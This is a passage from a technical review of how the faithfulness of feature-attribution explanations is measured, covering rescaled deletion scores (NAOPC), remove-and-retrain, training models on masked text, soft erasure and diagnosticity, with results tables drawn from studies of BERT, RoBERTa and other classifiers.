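Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n+1$, then the order with the best overall score also gives the best set at every size. This model violates that condition because the best single feature to delete is $x_1$, but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$. Additive models such as $f_1$ and $f_2$ always satisfy it.

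Edin and colleagues suggest that combinations like this may explain why classifiers for the news stories in AG News needed a beam size of 1,000, while 5 was enough for the other datasets, but they did not test this. They recommend doubling the beam size until the limits stop changing noticeably for two rounds in a row.

Beam search is impractical for individual pixels because a 224 × 224 image would need about 2.5 billion runs, even with a beam size of 1. Møller and colleagues instead keep the classifier fixed and train a second network to predict a high-scoring order from the image. They use this network to produce explanations, but a similar one could perhaps estimate NAOPC's limits.

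### Results for twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2, using five datasets and eight attribution methods. The first version of the paper covered only six models and three review datasets. The later version added AG News and SNLI.

The exact search on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words gave an upper limit of around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

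Rescaling sometimes changed how models ranked. On the same short reviews, Edin and colleagues explained six models with DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through all of a model's layers. The model with the highest raw comprehensiveness rose from 0.61 to 0.69 after rescaling, while another rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

The table shows the Kendall correlation between the raw and rescaled rankings on longer texts. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means that half of all pairs are in the opposite order.

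| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of attribution methods within a model mostly stayed the same. They cannot change on a single text, because NAOPC subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same range. They can change only when the evaluator averages scores over texts, because each text has its own best and worst possible scores.

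Rankings of models changed more, but how much depended on the dataset and the score. On the three review datasets, the correlations for comprehensiveness were 0.87 to 0.93, so rescaling reversed only about one pair of models in 15 to 30. Sufficiency changed more, partly because the raw scores were all below 0.2 and small shifts could reorder the models. The correlation of 0.25 for AG News comes from only three models, and with so few, swapping a single pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

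The experiments by Edin and colleagues support the conclusion that ranking models by their raw scores may give the wrong order, and that nobody can tell whether it has without computing the limits. This is weaker than their claim that the varying limits invalidate comparisons across models.

The effect of rescaling also depends on text length. If a model relies on one word out of four, its average fall ranges from 0.25 to 1, depending on when that word is removed. If it relies on one word out of 100, the range is 0.01 to 1, so rescaling hardly changes the score. Edin and colleagues think this is why rescaling had more effect on short texts.

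### Earlier studies that compared raw scores

Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that compared models in this way and may have reached misleading conclusions. Five propose training methods, including REGEX and IvRA, that are meant to make models more interpretable. Three examine explanations in different settings. For example, Chrysostomou and Aletras test them on reviews from unfamiliar sources. Two train models to explain their predictions, and one designs a new kind of network. Yoo and Qi's study of adversarial training has the same problem but is not on the list.

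Edin and colleagues did not rescale the scores of the models trained in these studies, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. Rescaling would be most useful where an earlier result has two plausible explanations. For example, the best method's score on Yelp rose from 0.20 to 0.64 after REGEX training. An upper limit close to 0.20 for the ordinary model would mean its explanations were already good, while a limit closer to 0.64 would mean the methods had been missing important words.

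Raw scores are safest for comparing attribution methods on one model, as Crothers and colleagues had also advised. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling for every other purpose, even comparing two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values. They suspect that scores based on a change of label have the same weakness, since a model that relies on fewer words needs fewer deletions to change its answer.

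### The gap between BERT and RoBERTa

Large differences between models remained after rescaling. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX's raw scores were 0.63 for BERT and 0.29 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Rescaling raised these to 0.75 and 0.44, narrowing the gap only from 0.34 to 0.31. The gap was about the same on IMDB.

Edin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods handle RoBERTa badly because of how the model works. Most methods rely on simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently. All the methods they tested scored poorly on RoBERTa, which fits their hypothesis, but they say confirming it would require studying the model's internal workings.

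*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, a later paper by Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), describes one mechanism that could be involved. When a model attends strongly to two positions that carry the same information, suppressing attention to either one shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays the same. Like the pairs in $f_3$, each position seems unimportant when tested alone. The paper proves that gradients nearly vanish in this situation, so gradient-based methods also underrate both positions. But the effect occurred in every language model the study examined, so it does not explain why RoBERTa's explanations should be worse than BERT's.

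### Random explanations still get different scores

Another possibility is that NAOPC itself favours some models. Every model's best explanation gets the same score, as does every model's worst, but the score for a random explanation varies between models. For the toy models, the average over all deletion orders is easy to calculate.

| Model | Worst order | Random order | Best order | Random order after rescaling |
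|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ ("or") | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| $f_4$ ("and") | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

A rescaled score of 0.5 is no better than chance for the linear models, better than chance for $f_3$, and worse than chance for $f_4$. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) explains why this happens in general. When features don't interact, deleting them in random order lowers the output in a straight line on average, but interactions can push that average above or below the line.

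The fidelity scores of classifiers A and B show the same effect. After rescaling, a random order scores 0.75 on A and only 0.25 on B. Raw fidelity favoured the brittle classifier, but rescaled fidelity favours the robust one whenever the explanation is imperfect.

If RoBERTa relies more than BERT on redundant evidence, as $f_3$ does, that alone could make an equally imperfect explanation score lower on RoBERTa. Rescaled scores for random orders would help test this, but Edin and colleagues do not report them.

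The relative area between curves, a score in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, has the opposite problem. It starts from the random-order curve, so a random explanation always gets 0. Its upper end is an ideal explanation whose first deletion does all the possible damage, which is impossible for most models. On this scale, perfect explanations of the toy models would score from 0.31 for $f_3$ to 0.73 for $f_2$. Measuring from the random-order score up to the model's own upper limit would solve both problems, although the shorter scale would magnify any noise.

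### Robustness and masked text

NAOPC does not measure robustness. Classifier B still changes its label when one word is removed, but its rescaled score is the same as A's. Rescaling also hides how concentrated a model's attributions are, since $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score 1. The entropy of their attributions differs, at 1.85 bits for $f_1$ and 1.16 for $f_2$ (lower means more concentrated). Someone choosing between two models would also need to measure robustness and attribution entropy.

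The limits also depend on how a model handles masked text. Edin and colleagues replaced words with the mask token, following a recommendation in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). GPT-2 has no such token, so they used its end-of-text marker. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on SNLI were similar, which means replacing the most important words first did about as much damage as replacing them last. They suspect the marker disturbed the model wherever it appeared.

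The search could make this problem worse, because it looks for the masked texts that disturb the model most. Zhou and Shah tested for this by adding random noise to the word rankings, which should quickly remove the advantage of a ranking that relied on a few freak combinations. The search's rankings deteriorated slightly faster than the other methods' on comprehensiveness, but still scored best after many words had changed places. This suggests that the upper limit does not depend much on freak combinations, for that classifier at least.

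Even without such quirks, the highest-scoring order may not be the correct explanation. Zhou and Shah trained classifiers on reviews with random labels and inserted sentences that revealed the label, so they knew which words the classifiers had to use. When only positive reviews contained an inserted sentence, the search for the highest-scoring order ranked 92 per cent of its words at the top, compared with 84 per cent for LIME. When both classes contained one, the search ranked 67 per cent at the top, compared with 72 per cent for LIME. Deletion was a poorer test of what the classifier used in the second case, because deleting a "positive" sentence does not create a "negative" one. An explanation could therefore get a perfect NAOPC score and still be less accurate than LIME's.

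### Texts with a narrow range

NAOPC becomes unstable when the best and worst orders have similar scores. If those scores are 0.01 and 0.02, a change of 0.002 in the raw score moves the rescaled score by 0.2. If they are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. This happens for any one-word text. With fidelity, it also happens for a harmless comment that the model keeps labelling "not toxic" whichever words are removed.

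An evaluator could leave such texts out, but then the average would cover only texts on which the model is sensitive to deletion. The evaluator could instead add up the scores and the ranges over the whole dataset, then divide the total score by the total range. Suppose an explanation is the worst possible on a text with a range of 0.01 and the best possible on one with a range of 0.50. Averaging the two rescaled scores gives 0.50, while dividing the totals gives 0.98. The second method keeps a nearly uninformative text from counting as much as an informative one, but it gives more weight to texts on which deletion has a large effect.

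### Raw scores in recent studies of compressed models

Researchers still compare raw scores across models, especially when they study ways to make models smaller. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five large language models. They found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency often got worse even when accuracy held steady, and concluded that pruning can make explanations less faithful. Two of the four authors had also worked on NAOPC, but this study uses unrescaled scores. The scores may have got worse because pruning changed the best and worst scores each model could get. Removing one layer from Llama-2 raised its accuracy on a set of film reviews from 62 to 78 per cent, so even light pruning can change a model's behaviour a lot.

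Computing time may be one reason. Edin and colleagues say that the time needed to calculate NAOPC grows in proportion to model size. A text that takes one minute with BERT (110 million parameters) would then take about an hour with a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) studies medical-imaging networks. When the researchers pruned weights at random, AOPC soon fell almost to zero, and they inferred that the heatmaps no longer matched how the network made its decisions. Accounting for the network's best and worst possible scores could change that conclusion. If heavy pruning leaves a network giving nearly the same output for every image, its highest possible AOPC is also close to zero, and even a perfect heatmap would score badly.

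Scores that stay the same are somewhat easier to interpret. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) found that storing image networks' weights at lower precision hardly changed their deletion and insertion areas. Changes in the explanations and in the limits could have cancelled out, but probably not in all five network designs tested.

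## Training models to handle missing words

Rescaling corrects for how far a model's output can fall, but not for how strange the masked texts are. Several researchers have addressed this by training models on texts with missing words. Some train new models only for the evaluation, while others train the model they want to explain to cope with missing words. The second approach tends to lower deletion scores, even though the explanations seem about as accurate as before, and sometimes more accurate.

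### Why masked text is unfamiliar to a classifier

BERT and RoBERTa first learn language by predicting hidden words, usually only 12 or 15 per cent of each text. Fine-tuning, which turns the language model into a classifier, normally uses whole texts, so the model may lose the ability to handle the placeholders that stand for hidden words. A deletion test can mask every word, and a classifier that sees no words should predict the most common class. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) found that ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks that class.

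Researchers disagree about why this matters. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that when accuracy falls, an evaluator can't tell whether the cause was lost information or an unfamiliar input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that this ambiguity doesn't arise for a single trained model, because the evaluator replaced the words and the prediction changed.

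Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the change depends largely on other things. Suppose a BERT model learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an evaluator explains each prediction by swapping the word for a placeholder. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for an input containing only the placeholder. No training example contained a placeholder, so this output depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings. The argument applies especially to comparisons between models, because two classifiers could learn the same thing about words and still get different deletion scores.

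### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Unfamiliar inputs can make a model change its answer for no good reason, as when BERT labelled heavily masked harmless comments as toxic. They can also leave a model confident even when they give it no basis for an answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by repeatedly deleting the least important words from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested models on SNLI and on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) or an image (VQA).

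The inputs often shrank to one or two words. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", with the passage left intact, the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People given such fragments did much worse than people given the full questions, with an F1 score of 32 instead of 81 on SQuAD and an accuracy of 41 per cent instead of 76 on VQA. Crowd workers showed little preference between the fragments and randomly shortened versions of the same length.

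This overconfidence distorts the two standard scores differently. An explanation that picked out only "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, so a nonsensical explanation would look excellent. Comprehensiveness can be low for words that ought to matter. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage described both teams' practice grounds. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable but hardly changed the model's confidence, so a heatmap that left the word out would be faithful. Feng and colleagues attribute the fault to the model, not the explanation.

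They tried to correct the fault by fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about the fragments. The training maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $x$ is a normal input with label $y$, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced input, $f$ gives the model's probabilities, and $H$ is their entropy, which is highest when the model considers every answer equally likely. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals. Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one point. The shortest fragments that preserved the prediction grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA.

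Training a model to lose confidence when words are missing may raise its comprehensiveness score, as with IvRA and UNIREX. Anyone who trains a model on incomplete texts has to choose what it should output for them, and that choice affects the score.

### Retraining after every deletion

Hooker and colleagues avoid testing models on unfamiliar inputs by training new models. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels in every training and test image, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each, and trains a new classifier on the damaged training images. If the new classifier is much less accurate than the original, the explanations must have identified useful pixels. The evaluator repeats this for each attribution method and each share of pixels.

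ROAR does not reward brittleness. The linear classifiers A and B differ only in their thresholds, so with exact attributions ROAR would delete the same words for both, train the same new classifiers and produce the same score. But that score would measure the new classifiers, not A or B. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model.

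The difference matters when evidence is redundant. Suppose "great" and "excellent" always appear together in positive reviews, and the original model uses only "great". A correct explanation highlights "great", but after the word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "excellent" and stays accurate, so the explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed.

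Retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight attribution methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each. These 120 runs were feasible for the small images of CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new classifier can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to reduce this problem. The problem also affects text if the explanations for the training examples use the correct label, because the choice of masked words then carries information about that label. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ROAR shares ROAD's bias towards blurry heatmaps.

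Madsen and other colleagues had earlier developed a version for text, recursive ROAR, to deal with redundancy. It masks the top tenth of the tokens, retrains, recomputes the importance scores on the masked texts, and then masks another tenth. In the example, once "great" is masked, "excellent" can rank as important in the next round. Recursive ROAR still requires repeated training, can reveal the label, and measures models other than the original.

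### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier once, on both whole and incomplete texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and has the same label. They call this counterfactual training.

Keeping the original label makes sense even when most of the evidence is gone. The same few visible words can appear in texts with different labels, and the model does best by giving each label the probability that those words support. With no words visible, that probability is the frequency of each class. A classifier trained this way on the mostly harmless Wikipedia comments should therefore learn to label a row of placeholders "not toxic", whereas ordinary training doesn't determine how it labels such an input. Random masking also teaches the model that gaps are unrelated to the label, whereas in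 ROAR they can reveal it.

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models with each training method on each of six datasets. Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points. In a separate test with 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens removed at random, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, such as masking them, cutting them out or replacing their vectors with zeros. An evaluator's choice of removal method should therefore matter much less for these models.

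Their results also show how deletion scores change when a model becomes sturdier. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, first after ordinary training and then after counterfactual training. The "highest found" column gives the best score any method reached, usually with a search that tried many sets of words for each text. On SST-2, where the texts were short enough to try every set, this score is the true maximum. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

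| Dataset | Highest found | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME as share of highest | Integrated gradients as share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0 → 86.2 | 82.2 → 75.3 | 34.0 → 43.2 | 93% → 87% | 39% → 50% |
| BoolQ | 72.8 → 47.8 | 52.0 → 36.3 | 16.8 → 12.2 | 71% → 76% | 23% → 26% |
| Evidence Inference | 56.3 → 38.7 | 47.6 → 34.0 | 26.5 → 20.9 | 85% → 88% | 47% → 54% |
| FEVER | 37.7 → 24.1 | 33.9 → 22.1 | 17.8 → 13.7 | 90% → 92% | 47% → 57% |
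| MultiRC | 40.0 → 28.6 | 39.8 → 28.6 | 15.5 → 11.8 | 99% → 100% | 39% → 41% |
| SST-2 | 56.3 → 49.3 | 52.4 → 45.8 | Not reported | 93% → 93% | Not reported |

LIME's raw faithfulness scores were lower for the models trained to handle missing words on all six datasets. The best possible scores also fell, and LIME's scores as a share of them stayed about the same on every dataset except SNLI, where the share dropped by six points. Integrated gradients' raw score fell on four of the five datasets with results, but its share of the best possible score rose on all five. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but these results don't suggest that the explanations got worse in general.

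NAOPC would also subtract the lowest possible score, which Hase and colleagues did not measure. Ordinary models probably have a higher minimum because they react more to any deletion. If so, subtracting it would make the sturdier models' explanations look even better by comparison.

Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models because they seem "more easily explained". They suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1, and so to reach a high score.

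The SNLI sufficiency results support this, and suggest that the overconfidence Feng and colleagues found also affects BERT. On ordinary models, the search found words that preserved all the original confidence, with an average sufficiency of −1.7 points. In the strictest setting, it could keep only about two of a typical text's 25 tokens. After counterfactual training, the best average was 14.2 points, so small sets of words no longer preserved the model's full confidence. The best sufficiency scores changed much less on the long-document datasets.

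Random masks do not exactly match the masks in a deletion test, because explanations choose words systematically. Training on masks from real explanations would match the test better, but could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. When Hase and colleagues used real explanations only in the last pass through the data, the scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models, which they took as a sign that the models trained this way were less robust.

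### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues developed a similar training method, masked fine-tuning, along with a test of whether it worked and a matching faithfulness score. They applied it to RoBERTa on 16 datasets:

1. They leave half of each training batch unmasked. For every text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent, then mask each token with that probability. The labels stay the same.
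2. They check whether texts masked according to an explanation look unusual to the trained model, using a statistical test called MaSF.
3. They mask the 10 per cent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, recompute the explanation on the masked text, and mask another 10 per cent. They repeat this until no words are left, recording the model's performance at each step.
4. They do the same with tokens in random order and measure the area between the two curves.

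MaSF first runs the model on randomly masked validation texts and records the range of values at many points inside the network. For a new text, it calculates how extreme each value is compared with that record, then combines the results into one probability. A very low probability means the text is unusual for the model, but a higher one doesn't prove that the text is typical.

Texts masked according to explanations passed the test consistently only after the model was fine-tuned on masked texts. Even then, a few datasets failed when every word was masked, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the record. On average, the models did as well on fully masked texts as a rule that always predicts the most common class.

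Average performance on whole texts did not fall across the 16 datasets, and on some it rose. The average excludes some failed training runs on two artificial question-answering datasets. In the worst case, three of the five runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed. Masked fine-tuning also needed about twice as many passes through the data.

The score in step 4 has a plain and a relative version. Let $b(q)$ be the model's performance after a share $q$ of the tokens has been masked in random order, and $p(q)$ its performance when the explanation sets the order. Then:

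$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 \big(b(q) - p(q)\big)\,dq \qquad\qquad \text{relative area} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(q) - p(q)\big)\,dq}{\int_0^1 \big(b(q) - b(1)\big)\,dq}$$

The denominator is the area for the ideal explanation, whose first deletion does as much damage as masking the whole text. A negative value means the explanation is worse than a random ordering.

The table gives the SST-2 results in percentages. Absolute methods rank words by the size of their influence. Signed methods separate words that support the label from words that count against it, and mask the supporting words first. Leave-one-out masks each word individually and measures the effect.

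| Attribution method | Area | Relative area | Relative area, recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | −12.2 | Not reported |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 105.6 | Not reported |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 54.9 | Not reported |
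| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3 | Not reported |
| Beam search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 187.3 | Not reported |

Integrated gradients scored 45.3 with masked fine-tuning and 32.9 with recursive ROAR. The explanations may suit the new models better, the new models may rely on fewer words, or recursive ROAR may have given scores that were too low because its gaps revealed the label. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect for reasons like these. The advantage also varies between datasets. On IMDB, integrated gradients scored 35.4 with masked fine-tuning and 35.1 with recursive ROAR.

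### Scores above 100 per cent

The relative area can exceed 100 per cent because masking words in the order an explanation gives can lower accuracy more than masking the whole text. Accuracy on fully masked SST-2 sentences is about 51 per cent, the share of the most common class. The two area scores imply that accuracy averaged about 81 per cent over the random-order curve. Over the beam-search curve it averaged about 25 per cent, 56 points lower, so the model was wrong on about three quarters of the sentences, far more often than if it had guessed.

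Some of these wrong answers are reasonable. If a search masks "funny" in "a funny but slow film", the remaining words suggest a negative review. Other wrong answers may occur because an odd combination of gaps confuses the model, as in an adversarial attack. The score does not distinguish between the two. A high score for a signed method is therefore evidence that it can find damaging deletions, but not always that it has found the words behind the original prediction.

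Random masking in training gives limited protection against such a search. There are about a million ways to mask a sentence of 20 tokens, and training covers very few of them. MaSF doesn't rule out the problem either, because it checks whether the model's internal activity is unusual, not whether its answer is sensible.

The relative scale is also hard to interpret on some tasks. On RTE, another dataset about whether one text follows from another, beam search scored 399.7. Its plain area was 51.3, slightly less than on SST-2, but random masking left the model only about 13 points above its fully masked performance on average. Dividing the plain area by that small number produced the high score.

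An absolute method can score highly simply because a model's predictions depend on only a few words. Most absolute methods scored around 90 per cent or more on a set of medical records about diabetes and on an artificial question-answering task called bAbI-2. Madsen and colleagues infer that few words are critical to the predictions on these tasks.

Masked fine-tuning removes one important cause of misleading scores, because it rewards a model for answering correctly when random words are missing. A classifier like B, which labels a review negative as soon as "superb" disappears, would be trained on many positive reviews with a word or two masked and learn to keep labeling them positive. IvRA and UNIREX, by contrast, reward a model for making mistakes when the highlighted words are missing.

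But by then it would no longer be classifier B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that developers must plan for the method before training, so it can't explain a model already in use. They argue that developers should deploy the model trained this way, which at least means that the scores describe the right model. They also accept that masked fine-tuning can be seen as training for robustness, and suspect that this partly explains why gradient methods scored higher than they did with recursive ROAR.

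They did not measure faithfulness on ordinary fine-tuned models, arguing that the score would be invalid there. They therefore did not directly test their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. Hase and colleagues' results show that comparing ordinary and masked fine-tuned models can still be informative if the comparison includes the best possible scores, because readers can then distinguish a change in those scores from a change in the explanations.

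The method also requires a model that can already handle placeholders, as BERT and RoBERTa can. For models that generate text, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding placeholders during pre-training, or stating in the prompt that some of the content has been redacted.

### Three dementia detectors with the same base model

Training a model on text with placeholders does not by itself make it handle missing words well. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, compared three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts, mostly of people describing a picture. All three used the same base model, settings, random seeds and training set of 213 transcripts. The test set had 48 transcripts.

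The method they wanted to examine, DAPF, puts the transcript into a template that ends with "Patient has diagnosis" and a placeholder. The model fills in the placeholder, and words such as "healthy" or "dementia" count as its answer. A second classifier gets the same text, including the template, and differs only in that it predicts from BERT's summary vector for the whole input. A third also predicts from the summary vector but gets the transcript without the template.

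DAPF was slightly more accurate, at 82.9 per cent against 80.8 for the other two. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then used integrated gradients to rank the words that supported a dementia diagnosis. Their deletion test measured how far the predicted probability of dementia fell when they masked the top-ranked words, and their insertion test measured how far it rose when they restored those words. Higher scores are better on both tests. The table shows means and standard deviations over five training runs.

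| Test and share of tokens | DAPF | Summary vector, same template | Summary vector, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 5% | 0.008 ± 0.016 | 0.030 ± 0.028 | 0.026 ± 0.029 |
| Deletion, 20% | 0.006 ± 0.013 | 0.043 ± 0.041 | 0.014 ± 0.033 |
| Deletion, 50% | −0.032 ± 0.014 | 0.026 ± 0.044 | 0.007 ± 0.028 |
| Insertion, 5% | −0.019 ± 0.019 | 0.028 ± 0.019 | 0.037 ± 0.023 |
| Insertion, 20% | −0.035 ± 0.040 | 0.079 ± 0.029 | 0.081 ± 0.039 |
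| Insertion, 50% | −0.092 ± 0.061 | 0.123 ± 0.042 | 0.122 ± 0.056 |

The differences between the models in deletion are mostly small compared with the variation between training runs. The models differ more clearly in insertion, and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that DAPF's explanations are less faithful. The template can't explain this difference, because the second classifier used it too. However, as the paper defines the two tests, restoring the masked words should return the original text, so insertion and deletion should give identical numbers. They don't, so the insertion test must have started from some other text, which the definition does not specify.

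DAPF's low deletion scores could mean that integrated gradients ranked its words badly, or that DAPF is less sensitive to missing words. A second set of results gives some support to the second explanation. When the researchers masked the half of the tokens with the largest attributions in either direction, the predicted probability of dementia rose by 0.18 for DAPF and by 0.39 and 0.33 for the other two models.

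But low sensitivity would produce scores near zero, and DAPF's insertion scores are negative. Restoring words that supposedly supported a dementia diagnosis made that diagnosis less likely. The ranking may be wrong, or the gaps may make a transcript look more like that of a person with dementia. The latter is plausible because DAPF also counts "disfluent" and "disordered" as dementia answers, and those words might fit a transcript full of gaps. If the gaps contain the same placeholder that DAPF fills in to make its diagnosis, they could also disturb the diagnosis in other ways.

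Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that masking half of a transcript may create off-distribution inputs, but they don't report a control that masks words in random order. Such a control would show whether gaps alone raise the predicted probability of dementia. Training all three models on partly masked transcripts would then show whether DAPF's disadvantage remains when masked inputs are no longer off-distribution. Both checks would probably take little compute, since the original experiments took about two and a half hours on a laptop.

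## Alternatives to full deletion: partial masking, small adversarial changes and planted cues

Masked fine-tuning changes the model to handle missing words. Other researchers change the test instead. Some remove only part of each word, and some look for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Others plant a cue in the training data, so they know in advance which words a correct explanation should highlight.

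### Partial masking

An ordinary deletion test treats all the top-ranked words alike. If two explanations pick out the same two words, they get the same score, even if one explanation rates the words 0.9 and 0.1 and the other rates them 0.5 and 0.5. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft erasure, which uses the importance scores themselves. It sets a random share of the numbers in each word's vector to zero:

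$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones in which each entry is 1 with probability $q_i$. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. If $a_i$ is the word's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important words lose the most. Soft sufficiency uses $q_i = a_i$, so important words keep the most. With $N$ as the fall in probability when the whole text is blanked, the scores simplify to:

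$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x')\big)}{N} \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x')\big)}{N}$$

Higher scores are better for both. With soft erasure, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many words to delete. The altered texts may also be closer to what the model was trained on, because soft erasure is a form of dropout, a standard training technique that randomly sets numbers inside a network to zero.

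### Diagnosticity

Zhao and Aletras tested whether soft erasure was an improvement using diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. The measure comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022). Nobody knows for certain which explanation is more faithful, so Chan, Kong and Liang paired explanations from real attribution methods with random scores for the same prediction, and assumed that the real ones were nearly always more faithful.

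Chan, Kong and Liang compared six metrics on three datasets, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. Comprehensiveness favoured the real explanation 76.7 per cent of the time for BERT and 75.5 per cent for a simpler network. Sufficiency did so 73.6 and 75.1 per cent of the time. The share of tokens deleted before the label changes, on which the fidelity score is based, did so only 67.6 and 64.0 per cent of the time. They point out that this measure also depends on a model's bias towards certain classes, as it did for Crothers and colleagues' toxicity classifiers.

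Zhao and Aletras got much lower figures. The table shows diagnosticity averaged over five attribution methods, where tossing a coin would give 0.50.

| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
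| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure raised both averages, but only soft comprehensiveness did better than chance, and only slightly. The ordinary scores favoured random explanations more often than real ones. Zhao and Aletras suggest one reason is that real explanations of long texts often highlight the same word repeatedly, while random choices cover more of the text. The choice of attribution methods probably matters too. Chan, Kong and Liang included LIME and a method that ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, and both work much like the deletion test.

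The soft scores have another weakness, because they depend on the size of the importance scores as well as their order. Suppose an explanation gives every word an importance of 0.9. Soft comprehensiveness then destroys nine tenths of the text and soft sufficiency keeps nine tenths of it, so both scores are high although the explanation says nothing about which words matter. On classifier A, the linear model with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, this explanation scores 0.89 and 0.98. The exact explanation, scaled so that "superb" has an importance of 1 and the other words 0.5, scores only 0.60 and 0.89. (These figures assume that zeroing part of a word's vector removes the same part of its contribution.)

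Something similar may have happened in one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news story about softball. Integrated gradients gave the story's words nearly equal importance and received soft scores of 0.997 and 0.962, while random importance received 0.003 and 0.315. Zhao and Aletras take this as a strength of the soft scores, but importance values that were both nearly equal and high would produce the same result on almost any model. Scaling every explanation's importance values to the same total would reduce the problem.

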